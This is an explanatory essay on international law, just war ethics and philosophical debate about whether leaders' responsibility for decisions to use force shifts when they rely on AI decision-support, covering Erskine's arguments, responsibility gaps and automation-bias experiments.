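# Who is responsible for the decision to use force when leaders rely on AI advice

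## The decision to go to war, the rules that restrain it, and where AI advice enters

A state's decision to go to war usually rests with a small number of political and military leaders. International law and the ethics of war both limit what those leaders may decide. The legal limits, known as *jus ad bellum*, govern when a state may resort to force and are separate from *jus in bello*, the rules on how armed forces may fight once a war has begun. Leaders have to apply *jus ad bellum* while unsure what another government intends. Some of the assessments they rely on now come from artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and scholars have begun to ask who is responsible for following the rules when AI supplied part of the advice.

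### The ban on force and its exceptions

The basic rule is Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter of 1945, which forbids member states to threaten or use force against the "territorial integrity or political independence" of another state.

The Charter contains two exceptions. The first is that the Security Council may authorise force under Article 42 if it has found a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and considers that sanctions and similar measures would not be enough. Nine of its fifteen members must vote in favour, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block the decision. The second exception is self-defence. Article 51 preserves the "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the necessary measures. Self-defence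 is collective when one state comes to the aid of another. A state that relies on Article 51 must report to the Council immediately. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) stresses that this state also bears the burden of justifying the force.

Some governments and scholars argue for a further exception that would allow force to stop mass atrocities inside another country. RULAC's *Use of force*, an online guide to the law of armed conflict, treats this exception as contested.

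Self-defence must also meet two conditions that Article 51 does not mention, necessity and proportionality. Both come from customary law, the rules that grow out of what states do and accept as binding. *The Virginia-Georgetown Manual Concerning the Use of Force Under International Law* (Graham, 2024) sets out the version that an international group of lawyers worked out over six years. Necessity means that a state may use force only when, and only for as long as, it has no workable way to end the attack without force. Retaliation for an attack that is already over fails this test. Proportionality limits the scale of the response to what is needed to stop the attack, which may be more or less force than the attacker used. The International Court of Justice applied the idea in 2005, when it doubted that raids across the border could justify Uganda's seizure of airports and towns hundreds of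 kilometres inside the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

Lawyers often trace both conditions to a quarrel between the United States and Britain over the *Caroline*, a steamer that British forces destroyed in American territory in 1837. In a phrase governments still quote, US Secretary of State Daniel Webster demanded that Britain show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

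The just war tradition, a body of moral thought several centuries old, also sets conditions for going to war. A state needs a just cause. Since 1945 this has mostly meant defending itself or others against aggression, though since the 1970s many writers have extended it to protecting people from mass atrocities. War must be the last resort, a condition close to legal necessity. The harm done by the whole war must not outweigh the good it is meant to achieve, which is a wider test than legal proportionality. There must also be a reasonable chance of success, a condition with no counterpart in the Charter. A state that faces an invasion may lawfully fight a hopeless defence, but on this view its leaders may do wrong by sacrificing lives for nothing.

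Together, these legal and moral expectations make up the norms of restraint. Nearly all of them require a forecast. Leaders must judge what the adversary will do and what would follow from acting or from waiting, so predictive software looks attractive to them.

### Force before an attack

Article 51 refers to an armed attack that "occurs", and lawyers disagree about how early a state may respond. The easiest case is a missile already in flight. Under Graham's manual, a state may act once the attacker has begun conduct that will end in harm, even before the harm arrives. Preventive force is used against a state that has the means to attack and perhaps the wish, but has done nothing to suggest that an attack is close. It is unlawful under the manual, and the great majority of governments that have taken a position agree at least that some threats are too undeveloped to justify force.

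Anticipatory self-defence falls between the two, and responds to an attack that appears imminent but has not been launched. Ashley Deeks, an American international lawyer, describes a scale in *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption* (2015). At the anticipatory end, a state must be virtually certain that the attack will happen, and of its time, place and author. Further along the scale, the state needs less certainty. The term "pre-emptive" is used loosely and can refer to almost any point on the scale.

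States disagree about when the law allows force against an expected attack. Germany's published position, which the manual cites, is that a state may not strike a prospective attacker who has not yet initiated an attack. Australia's Attorney-General argued in 2017 that a state may act when the attacker is clearly committed and the victim would otherwise lose its last chance to defend itself effectively. Some governments have adopted a longer list of factors, the Bethlehem Principles, which the British lawyer Daniel Bethlehem drew up for self-defence against armed groups. One factor is the probability of an attack, which is the kind of quantity a predictive model produces. Other states, especially in the Global South, reject anticipatory self-defence altogether, as the international lawyer Marko Milanovic told Middle East Eye.

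Chatham House's *With Iran attacks, President Trump is making the use of force the new normal* (2026) sets out a fairly strict version of the permissive view, in which a state may strike first only if the other side has both readied its forces for an immediate attack and decided to launch it. The article gives Israel's first strike on Egypt in 1967 as a lawful example, though other lawyers dispute that reading. In 1981, by contrast, the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of the Iraqi nuclear facility at Osirak. The United States joined the vote, arguing that military capacity alone does not justify a defensive strike.

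The argument returned on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. In a letter to the Security Council on 10 March, the United States relied partly on a claim of imminent threat, which it said should be judged in light of decades of Iranian conduct. A former drafter of such letters rejects that reasoning in Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026), because past hostility does not show that an attack is coming. The Jerusalem Institute of Justice's *Legal Position* (2026), an advocacy group's brief, defends the strikes as lawful pre-emptive self-defence. Most lawyers who have written on the subject disagree, and a separate article in Just Security describes a broad consensus forming that the operation went beyond self-defence. But no court or treaty has settled what "imminent" means, so leaders who want to strike first have some room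 to choose the definition that suits them.

### Who advises and who decides

Constitutions arrange the decision differently, and much of the process is secret. The table gives a simplified model.

| Position | Task | Role in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analyst | Interprets information about other states and writes an assessment | Advises |
| Chief of defence | As the most senior officer, judges the military threat and proposes options | Advises, then carries out the order |
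| Legal adviser | Assesses whether each option complies with the law | Advises |
| Minister of defence | Questions the military advice and takes a proposal to the head of government | Mainly advises; may share in a cabinet decision |
| Head of government | Chooses whether to use force, alone or with a cabinet | Decides |
| Legislature | Approves, refuses or scrutinises the use of force | Decides in some states, oversees in others |

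In the United States, the president is both head of government and commander-in-chief, while the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. The Carnegie Endowment describes continuing US disagreement over whether the Iran campaign counts as a war for that purpose.

The line between advising and deciding is less clear in practice than in the model. A head of government cannot watch a neighbour's missile sites in person. In *AI and expertise*, Martin, writing under a pen name as a counterintelligence analyst for the CIA's in-house research centre, describes how decision-makers delegate both observation and interpretation to a specialised intelligence service. By the time a warning reaches the leader, who is often the person furthest from the evidence, several people may have summarised it, and each summary can drop a doubt that the previous one contained.

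Advisers can also restrain leaders from using force. The *Just Security* article on the American letter argues that senior government lawyers and the president's closest advisers have a duty to explain early on what the limits on force are, because a legal justification written after the decision restrains no one. The article states just as clearly that the decision to attack Iran was the president's own.

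### Two kinds of system

AI can enter this chain in two ways. A decision-support system gives predictions, assessments or recommendations to the people who make the final decision. An automated self-defence system can itself start a use of force in response to signs of attack. Toni Erskine of the Australian National University and Steven Miller of Harvard start from this distinction in their work on AI and the resort to force. They write in *Computer says, "war"* (2026) that decision-support software may displace some of the people along the chain, but that humans remain the final arbiters.

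The case for automation is that machines can respond faster than people. Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018), in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, give the example of cyber attacks, which can unfold faster than any official can react. To their knowledge, most cyber defences at the time only protected the systems under attack, for instance by raising firewalls or disconnecting from outside networks. A state could also program its systems to disable the attacker's computers, and a strong enough counter-attack could amount to a use of force. Erskine and Miller warn that autonomous aircraft or underwater vehicles from rival states might react to one another and escalate a conflict that neither government intended.

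With automated self-defence, leaders decide beforehand, when they authorise the system and set the conditions under which it may act. With decision support, a person sees the system's output and then approves or rejects a particular use of force. That makes it easier to identify a responsible human, but that person can also cite the output in their own defence.

### Tools in use and tools in prospect

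Between 2019 and 2021, intelligence officers in a US special forces unit worked with Silicon Valley contractors on Raven Sentry, a model for predicting insurgent attacks in Afghanistan. It looked for links between records of past violence and open sources such as weather data, social-media posts, news reports and commercial satellite images. It reportedly predicted when and where attacks would come, and how many people they would kill, with 70 per cent accuracy, though that figure is hard to interpret without the rate of false alarms. Raven Sentry shows that militaries can build and use software that forecasts attacks, but its task was to predict attacks within a war that the United States had already been fighting for eighteen years by 2019.

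Representatives of Rhombus Power, a national security consultancy, wrote in 2023 that its models had anticipated Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine four months ahead and, about four weeks before it began, had estimated the start "almost to the day". The models searched about ten years of data for patterns that had preceded earlier events, using signs such as logistics activity, weapons flows, suspicious payments and the tone of media reports. The company published this account after the invasion and, because it sells forecasts, has an incentive to publicise successes. Its claim is therefore stronger evidence that governments are offered such products than that the products work well.

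The evidence from intelligence agencies is firmer. The CIA has used AI to produce its first report with no human involvement, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). The agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, expects AI "co-workers" in all of its analytic platforms within two years. The CIA tested 300 AI projects in a year, and Ellis insists that people will still make the important decisions, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*. In the model chain, software has begun to do some of the analyst's work, while people still hold the positions above the analyst.

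Military planning staffs are also starting to use AI. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, awarded Scale AI a prototype contract for Thunderforge, a planning and decision-support system. DefenseScoop (2025) names the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and for Europe as its first users. Its stated purposes include developing campaigns, allocating resources across a whole theatre and "strategic assessment" (Defense One, 2025). A prototype contract does not show that anyone has relied on the system in a crisis. US Space Command has used AI tools in its planning. In November 2025, more than 70 leaders met to work on its 2026 campaign order with three of them. *US Space Command APEX summit explores AI for campaign planning* (Oxford, 2026) reports that staff checked what the tools produced.

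The most extensive documented use comes from the war on Iran, after the decision to attack. US Central Command confirmed to Bloomberg that it used several AI tools to screen incoming data. People familiar with the operations told Manson (2026), in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*, that these included Palantir's Maven Smart System, which draws on more than 150 data sources, and Anthropic's language model Claude. American forces hit more than 2,000 targets in roughly the first week. This use falls under *jus in bello*. CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* notes that the Pentagon has not explained exactly how it deploys the tools. NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests* describes one possible use, in which an analyst asks a chatbot how to respond to an enemy unit and receives several options, including an airstrike,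 to send to a commander for approval. It would take little change to produce a similar list for a head of government, but a sales demonstration is not evidence that anyone has done so.

None of these accounts shows a leader starting a war on the advice of an AI tool. Erskine and Miller hold that AI already contributes indirectly to such decisions, through the collection and analysis of intelligence. They call a more direct contribution "imminent and inevitable" because the tools are spreading everywhere else, forecasts of an adversary's behaviour are valuable, and states fear falling behind their rivals. Deeks and colleagues suspected in 2018 that machine learning was already informing decisions on force more than outsiders realised, although several steps away from national leaders. But they were unsure that enough accurate historical data existed to train a model, partly because many older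 records are not in electronic form. Indirect influence is well supported, but direct influence is so far only a reasonable expectation, and secrecy would make early instances hard to detect.

### The recommendation

Erskine led a research project on AI and the resort to force from 2022 to 2025, funded by Australia's Department of Defence. The project's August 2025 report, *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, places responsibility for these decisions with a state's political and military leaders and the "relevant executive and legislative bodies". Erskine recommends stating explicitly that guidance from a decision-support system does not shift or dilute that responsibility.

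Relying on AI advice about going to war raises two worries. The first is what Erskine calls misplaced responsibility, which is treating a machine as if it held duties that remain with people and states. The second is predicted permissibility, the risk that a model's output makes an uncertain judgement about going to war look certain. Either could make a particular war seem more acceptable than it is and, over time, weaken the norms that restrain states from going to war.

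The recommendation is advice from scholars, not Australian policy. Senior Australian officials commented on the project's policy briefs at a meeting in July 2024, but the authors alone are responsible for the content. The recommendation lists leaders, executives and legislatures without dividing the work among them, and it doesn't mention analysts, lawyers or software suppliers. It also leaves open the meaning of "responsibility", which can mean a duty to do something beforehand, such as checking a warning, or being answerable afterwards for what was done.

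### An invented case

Suppose a government's intelligence service uses a decision-support system to forecast attacks by other states. The system forecasts that a neighbour will attack within a week. The warning goes up the chain to the chief of defence, who recommends striking first. The head of government agrees, and the armed forces carry out the strike. It later emerges that the neighbour had planned no attack, though nobody in the chain had lied.

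The neighbour had not attacked anyone and the Security Council had not authorised force, so the government can appeal only to anticipatory self-defence. On the German view, that claim fails at once. On the more permissive views, it depends on whether an attack was imminent, and a forecast of an attack is not the same as an observed order to attack. Even if the warning was accurate, the government would have had some days to contact the neighbour directly, seek a mediator or request an emergency session of the Council, which counts against both necessity and last resort. Graham's manual says that intelligence reports may help to show that an attack is imminent, but stresses that interpreting them takes judgement. A state that judges wrongly may be condemned and accused of using force unlawfully itself.

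Who is responsible may depend on facts not yet established, including what the legal adviser, the minister and the legislature knew before the strike, what the tool's makers had disclosed about its limits, and whether anyone asked what the warning was based on.

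## Can responsibility move from a leader to a machine?

The head of government in the invented case might say afterwards that the system was wholly or partly responsible because it had forecast an attack. Erskine's recommendation rules out both defences. Erskine (2024) gives the philosophical argument for this recommendation in *AI and the future of IR* (international relations).

1. Only a moral agent can have duties or deserve blame.
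2. A moral agent must be able to understand moral requirements, reflect on its own reasons, revise them and act on the result.
3. Most adults and most states can do this.
4. Present AI systems cannot.
5. When several moral agents bring something about together, the responsibility of each is no smaller than if it had acted alone.
6. Relying on an AI system therefore neither transfers a leader's responsibility nor reduces it.

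A moral agent is someone who can understand what morality requires and act on it, so even a ruthless dictator is one. A small child acts with purpose but is not yet a moral agent, and adults do not blame children as they blame one another.

The first four steps show that a machine cannot take over a leader's responsibility, but not that the leader keeps it. A responsibility that nobody else can take over might lapse, and most of the difficulty is in working out whether it does.

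### Duties before the decision and blame after it

Philosophers distinguish forward-looking responsibility, a duty someone has before an act, from backward-looking responsibility, being answerable for the act afterwards. Before the strike, the head of government had a duty to find out whether the neighbour was really about to attack, and afterwards must answer for whether they tried. A leader who never checks a warning has neglected that duty even if the attack turns out to be real. Checking everything, however, may not prevent a leader from starting a war by mistake.

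According to Erskine, an agent has a particular duty only if it is able to carry it out. A state with few resources and little independence, for example, may have no duty to talk its neighbour out of a massacre. An agent also deserves blame only if it could have acted otherwise, so we might excuse a soldier who is forced at gunpoint to shoot a civilian.

On this view, many people have some duty of restraint. Presidents and prime ministers do because their office gives them secret intelligence and control of weapons. Commanders and soldiers do too, as do most adult citizens of democracies, who can vote against a government likely to fight an unjust war and protest if it starts one.

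Misplaced responsibility can involve blame as well as duties, and it need not involve a machine. Erskine thinks the mistake is tempting because responsibility is a burden and people like to be rid of it. Governments already make it when they say that "the international community" must act, since that phrase names no body capable of acting. An AI system gives a leader two new ways to make the mistake. The leader may believe that the system in effect made the decision, or may think of the system as a partner and feel only half responsible, although no one else is responsible for the other half. Erskine compares this with a soldier's excuse of following superior orders, and suspects that an appeal to an algorithm will look more respectable. Researchers have tested whether AI advice makes people feel less responsible, but a leader can still have a duty that they feel relieved of.

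### The state as well as its leaders

No president can wage a war alone. Erskine infers that blame aimed only at individuals would leave out part of what happened, and that the state is a moral agent in its own right. An organisation qualifies if it has

- an identity beyond the identities of its members;
- a procedure that can commit it to a policy some or all members did not favour, and that lets it review its reasons;
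- the means to carry out its decisions;
- continuity over time, and a conception of itself as a unit.

Most states meet these conditions, but failed states do not, nor do informal groupings such as the G7, whose member states are responsible instead. A state is responsible in addition to its leaders. If the government in the invented case lost an election a month after the strike, the state would still owe its neighbour an explanation, and the former head of government would still have to answer for giving the order.

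Philosophers disagree about whether a state can be a moral agent. In *Responsibility for States' Actions*, Collins and Lawford-Smith treat it as an open question whether a state is an agent at all, let alone a moral one. In *Moral Agents and Legal Persons* (2017), the political theorist Sean Fleming compares two theories. On the agential theory, a state is responsible because it is a moral agent, much like a human being. On the functional theory, which prevails in international law, a state is responsible because it is a legal person that acts through individuals, rather as a client acts through a lawyer. Fleming sees much to gain from the functional theory, partly because it avoids the usual objections to treating an organisation as a moral agent. In *Reply to Critics*, he defends a reading of Thomas Hobbes on which the state resembles a fictional character. Erskine rejects any suggestion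 that states' agency is a fiction.

There is a similar dispute about companies. *Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* argues that treating companies as moral agents is a mistake, and that this mistake explains why campaigns for corporate responsibility achieve so little. The same worry applies to states, because officials may speak of the state's guilt to avoid their own.

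But Erskine's conclusion about AI does not depend on which side of this argument is right. If the functional theory is right, the state is still responsible for the strike, because its officials ordered it in the state's name, using the software as a means. The theory would, however, rule out the idea that the state itself, and not only its officials, can fail to reflect before it acts.

### Whether an AI system could be a moral agent

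Engineers call a machine autonomous when it works without human intervention. The Phalanx, a missile-defence system on US Navy ships, can search for a target, track it, fire and assess the result by itself. Erskine regards this as autonomy in a very weak sense, because the system only reacts. A moral agent needs what she calls reflexive autonomy, which a machine would have only if it could evaluate and revise its built-in instructions and act for its own reasons. Until then, its plans remain those of the people who designed and operate it. Erskine takes no position on whether a machine could ever have reflexive autonomy.

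Erskine and Miller apply the test to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They argue that these models only appear to deliberate, understand and reflect on themselves, and in fact work by predicting which symbol is likely to come next. But describing how a system produces its output does not settle what it can do, just as describing nerve cells firing does not settle whether a person is deliberating. Current AI agents plan long tasks, test their own work and drop failing approaches, so it has become hard to maintain that they do not deliberate in any sense. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that revising a plan to reach a goal set by somebody else is different from asking whether the goal is right and being prepared to reject it for moral reasons. A tool that a government buys to forecast attacks has no role in questioning goals this way, and nobody has shown that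 any present system meets Erskine's full test.

Some philosophers set a lower standard for machine responsibility. Danaher (2022) reports in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that Christian List has argued that some AI systems may resemble organised groups closely enough to bear a form of moral and legal responsibility, and that Daniel Tigard has suggested that some kinds of responsibility may suit some machines. Erskine cannot answer List by pointing out that machines lack consciousness and emotion, because states lack them too and she counts states as moral agents. The disagreement has to be about whether a given machine can reflect on its reasons, which is partly a question of fact, and the answer could change in a few years.

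Robert Sparrow's view would exclude machines more firmly. According to Erskine, Sparrow argued in 2007 that it makes sense to hold a weapon system responsible only if we can punish or reward it, and that this requires the capacity to suffer. Erskine replies that blame can be coherent and useful even where punishment is impossible. Sparrow's condition also seems to rule out holding states responsible, since a state does not suffer, although its people do when other countries impose sanctions on it.

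Other writers describe AI as more than a tool without calling it a moral agent. The policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025) refers to "distributed agency" between soldiers and machines. *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?* (2025) concludes that decision-support systems are active participants in decisions rather than passive tools. Both descriptions are fair if they mean that software changes which options people consider and how they choose, but a forecast can do the same without having any duties. AIhub published a warning that describing a system's independence as moral agency gives people language for deflecting responsibility.

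If List is right about some future system, that system would be in roughly the same position as a human intelligence analyst is now. The analyst is a moral agent, but nobody thinks the prime minister's duty to decide well about war passes to the analyst when the analyst's report arrives. So the leader's duty would remain even if the machine were a moral agent, though the machine might also be to blame afterwards.

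### Sharing responsibility without dividing it

That answer assumes that one person's responsibility does not shrink when others are responsible too. Michael Barnett, who has written on the United Nations and the Rwandan genocide, complains that guilty parties name so many others that their own share becomes "a meaningless fraction".

Erskine, in *Coalitions of the Willing and Responsibilities to Protect* (2014), argues that each person's blame does not shrink as more people share it, the way each person's part of a compensation bill does. She draws on an example from the philosopher Virginia Held, in which passers-by find a man trapped in a collapsed building and can free him only by moving the beams together. If they stand and watch while he bleeds to death, none of them is guilty of only a fraction of the failure. Erskine adds that each has more responsibility than an isolated bystander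 would, because agents who can cooperate are able to do things that none could do alone.

Erskine's argument may not cover everyone in a chain of command. It concerns agents who deliberately act together towards a common goal, with compatible interests, a willingness to cooperate and some capacity to plan jointly. The head of government, the minister and the chief of defence in the invented case fit that description. An engineer who trained the model years earlier may not, and an analyst who described troop movements without knowing that anyone was considering a strike may not either. They had their own duties, such as reporting known faults, but it would be odd to hold them fully responsible for the war. People who are fully responsible are also not always equally to blame. A minister who argued unsuccessfully for waiting is less to blame than one who said nothing.

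Luciano Floridi proposes, as Erskine describes it, that when people and machines in a network together produce a harm that none of them intended, every member is fully responsible but not at fault. Erskine thinks full responsibility without fault is close to a contradiction, and objects that the scheme makes it pointless to ask who is a moral agent. The scheme has some practical appeal before anything goes wrong, since everyone in the network would have a reason to prevent errors. It would be less satisfying after the strike, when the neighbour wants to know who acted wrongly. A leader would gain little from it, because it does not reduce anyone's share of responsibility.

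### Better tools and higher expectations

Erskine adds that AI can increase a leader's responsibility. The philosopher Onora O'Neill observed that people who take on a role gain powers to act and to foresee that they would not naturally have. We already expect a prime minister to know more about a neighbouring country's army than a private citizen does, because a prime minister has an intelligence service. Erskine reasons that if a decision-support system lets a government foresee more, we should expect more from that government when it judges whether force is permissible.

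This follows only if the tool improves the leader's judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), revised in 2023, explains that computers can help people think through the consequences of their actions, but can also hide the assumptions behind their output. Its example is software that some American judges have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. An investigation found that judges did not fully understand how the program calculated its scores, partly because the method was a trade secret. A head of government who receives a figure without being told what it is based on has more information, but may be no better able to judge it.

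Where a tool is reliable, the higher expectation also applies to leaders who refuse to use it. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a chapter published by a US Defense Department study centre, Filler argues that a commander who rejects a more precise system to feel morally safe accepts avoidable harm. Filler is writing about the conduct of war, but the point also applies to the decision to start one. If a well-tested model would have shown that a neighbour's troop movements were a routine exercise, a leader who ignored it and struck would have to answer for that choice.

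### When nobody could have known

Critics can use Erskine's own condition that an agent must have been able to act otherwise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most theories of moral responsibility require that a person had some control over the outcome, could have known that harm might follow, and acted freely. In the invented case, the forecast might have been wrong because of a misleading pattern in the model's training data that no test available at the time would have revealed. The head of government would then have been unable to understand or foresee the error, and would have had no control over how the model reached its result. Since the machine cannot be responsible, it begins to look as if nobody is.

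Andreas Matthias first formulated the responsibility gap in 2004, as Danaher recounts. When an ordinary machine fails, we trace the failure to the people who designed or ran it, because they set its operating limits. Matthias argued that this stops making sense for machines that learn from experience, since their makers no longer determine what the machines do. Society then has to choose between giving up such machines and accepting harms for which it can hold no one responsible. Sparrow drew a stricter conclusion for weapons, that armies should not use autonomous systems if nobody can be responsible for what they do.

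Danaher describes a European Commission report on driverless vehicles that distinguishes several responsibility gaps. After an accident, there may be no one to explain it publicly, no one to blame, or no one to pay damages. Beforehand, there may be no one with the duty to prevent harm, or no one inclined to take responsibility. A state can choose to close most of these gaps. It can name the official who must explain a mistaken strike, set aside money for the victims, and give someone the duty to test the system. Under one such arrangement, which Mitja Sienknecht calls proxy responsibility, a person or body takes responsibility for a system's output. A state cannot fill the gap in blame this way, because a rule that names someone as responsible does not make that person guilty of anything.

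A gap is also different from what philosophers call the problem of many hands, in which many people did something wrong and it is hard to say how much each contributed. In the 1980s, for example, a computer-controlled radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses to six patients and contributed to three deaths. The causes included software errors, poor testing, a confusing interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and weak follow-up of accident reports. An inquiry into a mistaken war would probably find the same problem. A gap, in which everyone acted reasonably and the disaster still happened, should be rarer.

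Tigard doubts that responsibility gaps exist. He argues that if we can trace the harm to a human, that human is responsible, and if we cannot, no one deserved blame and it was a mistake to demand a culprit. This will sound inadequate to the families of people killed in the strike, because a government chose to carry it out.

### Answering for the decision to rely on the tool

The most common reply to Matthias is that the leader did not control the model's output but did control whether to act on it, and knew, or should have known, that it might be wrong. Filler holds that any gap in accountability results from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions, not from the technology. Filler considers trusting an algorithm without question ethically the same as ordering an attack based on an unverified report, and argues that nobody may ethically use a system in a setting where nobody can reliably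 understand how it will behave. In Filler's analogy from the US Navy, a captain whose ship collides with another through negligence loses the command even if the captain was asleep at the time, because a captain must build a crew that acts responsibly without constant supervision.

The reply is stronger for decisions about going to war than for decisions in, say, medicine. A doctor who distrusts a diagnostic program must still treat the patient somehow. But the norms of restraint forbid force unless certain conditions hold, so a leader who cannot tell whether a forecast is sound usually has a reason not to attack, and cannot use that uncertainty as an excuse for striking.

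The reply has several weaknesses, however. A leader can know that a tool sometimes fails without knowing that it is failing now. Every source of intelligence is fallible, including experienced human analysts, so if relying on a fallible source were enough for blame, leaders would deserve blame for every honest error. Blaming the leader therefore requires showing that it was unreasonable to rely on this tool, for this purpose, with the checks available. Filler's own point about refusing AI makes this harder to show, because a leader who may be at fault for ignoring a good system is not automatically at fault for using one.

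The person who chose to use an AI tool may not be the person who decides on war. A new head of government might inherit an intelligence service that has relied on an AI system for years, under a contract that a predecessor's officials signed. When a warning reaches the leader, it may not be obvious that software helped produce it. The leader has a duty to ask, but others made the original choice to rely on the system.

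The analogy of the sleeping captain also proves less than Filler needs. Removing an officer from command can be fair as a condition of the job even if the officer is not much to blame. The analogy therefore supports the view that leaders must answer for what happens under their authority, and perhaps resign, but not that they are guilty of what they could not have known.

The standard for carelessness changes as people gain experience with a technology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released one of the first computer worms, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, as an experiment. It spread much faster than he expected. Today nobody would accept his surprise as an excuse, but the computer scientist Batya Friedman asked whether he was negligent, given how little experience the field had with such programs. The first leaders to rely on AI forecasts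 of war could also plead inexperience. That excuse would be weak if they knew the technology was untried, since that is a reason for caution with a decision as serious as using force. It will get weaker with each failure that becomes public.

### Whether some gaps are acceptable

Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome, although most writers on the subject assume they are bad. His case rests on tragic choices, in which two moral demands conflict and every option involves a real wrong. A doctor who can save only one of two patients faces such a choice. People cope by telling themselves that there was no real conflict, by handing the choice to someone else, or by making it and living with the guilt. Each response has drawbacks. Handing the choice to another person shifts the burden to them, whereas handing it to a machine may mean that no one bears it. Danaher says that to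 get this relief, we must accept that sometimes nobody is responsible. He does not claim that such gaps are always good or that it is always right to delegate to machines.

Decisions about force can be tragic in this sense. Leaders who could stop a massacre abroad only by bombing a city will have deaths on their conscience either way. But that burden is useful, because a leader who expects to live with the deaths has a motive to look for another way. Leaving the choice to a machine would also relieve the people who ordered the attack, while the harm would fall largely on foreigners who never agreed to the arrangement. In the invented case, the head of government believed something false about the neighbour's plans, rather than facing two irreconcilable duties. An argument about moral conflict is therefore no reason to stop asking how they came to believe it.

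### The invented case with two different leaders

Imagine first that the head of government was careless. The chief of defence reported that an attack was likely within a week, and the leader approved the strike that evening without asking where the warning came from, how often the system had raised false alarms, or whether anyone had tried to speak to the neighbour. This leader meets all three of the usual requirements for blame. The leader could have refused, could have learned about the system's limits by asking, and acted under no compulsion. The forecast explains why the leader held a false belief, but doesn't excuse acting on it unchecked. Even if questions about the model could not have revealed its fault, the leader would have little excuse, because a telephone call to the neighbour might have exposed the mistake.

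Now imagine a careful leader who asks what the forecast is based on and hears an honest account of the system's record. Analysts who have not seen the forecast make their own assessment and also expect an attack. The neighbour refuses to talk, and mediation fails. On the sixth day the leader orders the strike. An inquiry later discovers that the analysts had unknowingly relied on the same corrupted data as the model.

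The careful leader had the same duties as the careless one and seems to have carried them out. They must still explain the decision in public, and the state must still answer to its neighbour. Whether the law would excuse the mistake is a separate question. But it would be unfair to blame this leader as heavily as the careless one, and if the checks were as thorough as anyone could have made them, it may be unfair to blame them for the error at all. Erskine's claim that AI advice leaves responsibility undiluted therefore holds for the duty to decide well and the obligation to answer for the decision afterwards. It is too strong if it also means that every leader who acts on a false forecast is equally to blame. Taking care reduces the leader's blame without moving any of it to the machine. If the supplier knew the data was corrupted and kept quiet, the people who hid it would be to blame.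 If nobody knew or could have found out, there might be no one to blame for the deaths, just as there might be after an honest mistake by a human analyst.

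## Whether AI advice makes people feel less responsible

Leaders may feel that a machine has taken on part of their duty to decide well, even though the whole duty remains theirs. Erskine's warning about misplaced responsibility is partly a psychological claim that researchers can test. In the mid-2000s, well before current AI, Mary Cummings, an American engineer and former Navy fighter pilot, argued that a computer interface can act as a "moral buffer", creating psychological distance between people who use a weapon system and the harm they do with it. This began as an argument about design and needed experiments to support it. Erskine and Miller cite Cummings when they warn that leaders who mistake software for a responsible agent may feel "off the moral hook".

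It also combines three effects. In the invented case, the head of government might accept the forecast too readily, feel less responsible for the strike afterwards, or face less blame from voters and other governments. Any of these can happen without the others. A leader who accepts a forecast without question can still feel fully responsible for the deaths. Checking the forecast carefully might leave a leader at peace with the decision but still facing public anger. An experiment on how often people follow a computer's advice is therefore not evidence about whether they feel less responsible or receive less blame.

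### Following the advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without looking for evidence against it. It can lead people to act on wrong advice, or to do nothing because the system gave no alert. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a computer's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

Relying too much on an automated system and wrongly rejecting its output can both lead to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which identification errors by the automated Patriot missile system, and a habit of relying on its automated settings, contributed to three deaths. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives an opposite example. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting the output of their combat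 system, which had correctly identified the plane as civilian.

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or to an adversary. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

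People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated chance of changing was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. A little familiarity with AI seems to have made people more receptive than none. The advice was often right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, and many people who kept their answer may already have agreed with the advice. People changed their answers most often for a human analyst with extensive training, but they favoured AI over a human when the adviser was still in training.

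In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a picture guide, and the survey group did so in 9.0 per cent. Counting only the rounds with wrong advice, the estimates were about 8 per cent for the cadets and 18 per cent for the survey group.

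The cadets' training may explain the difference, but the experiment cannot prove it. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, which were higher among the cadets (77 per cent of aircraft identified correctly, against 52 per cent for the public). But the cadets also took the survey three years after the public, when AI was more familiar, and fewer than half of those invited completed it.

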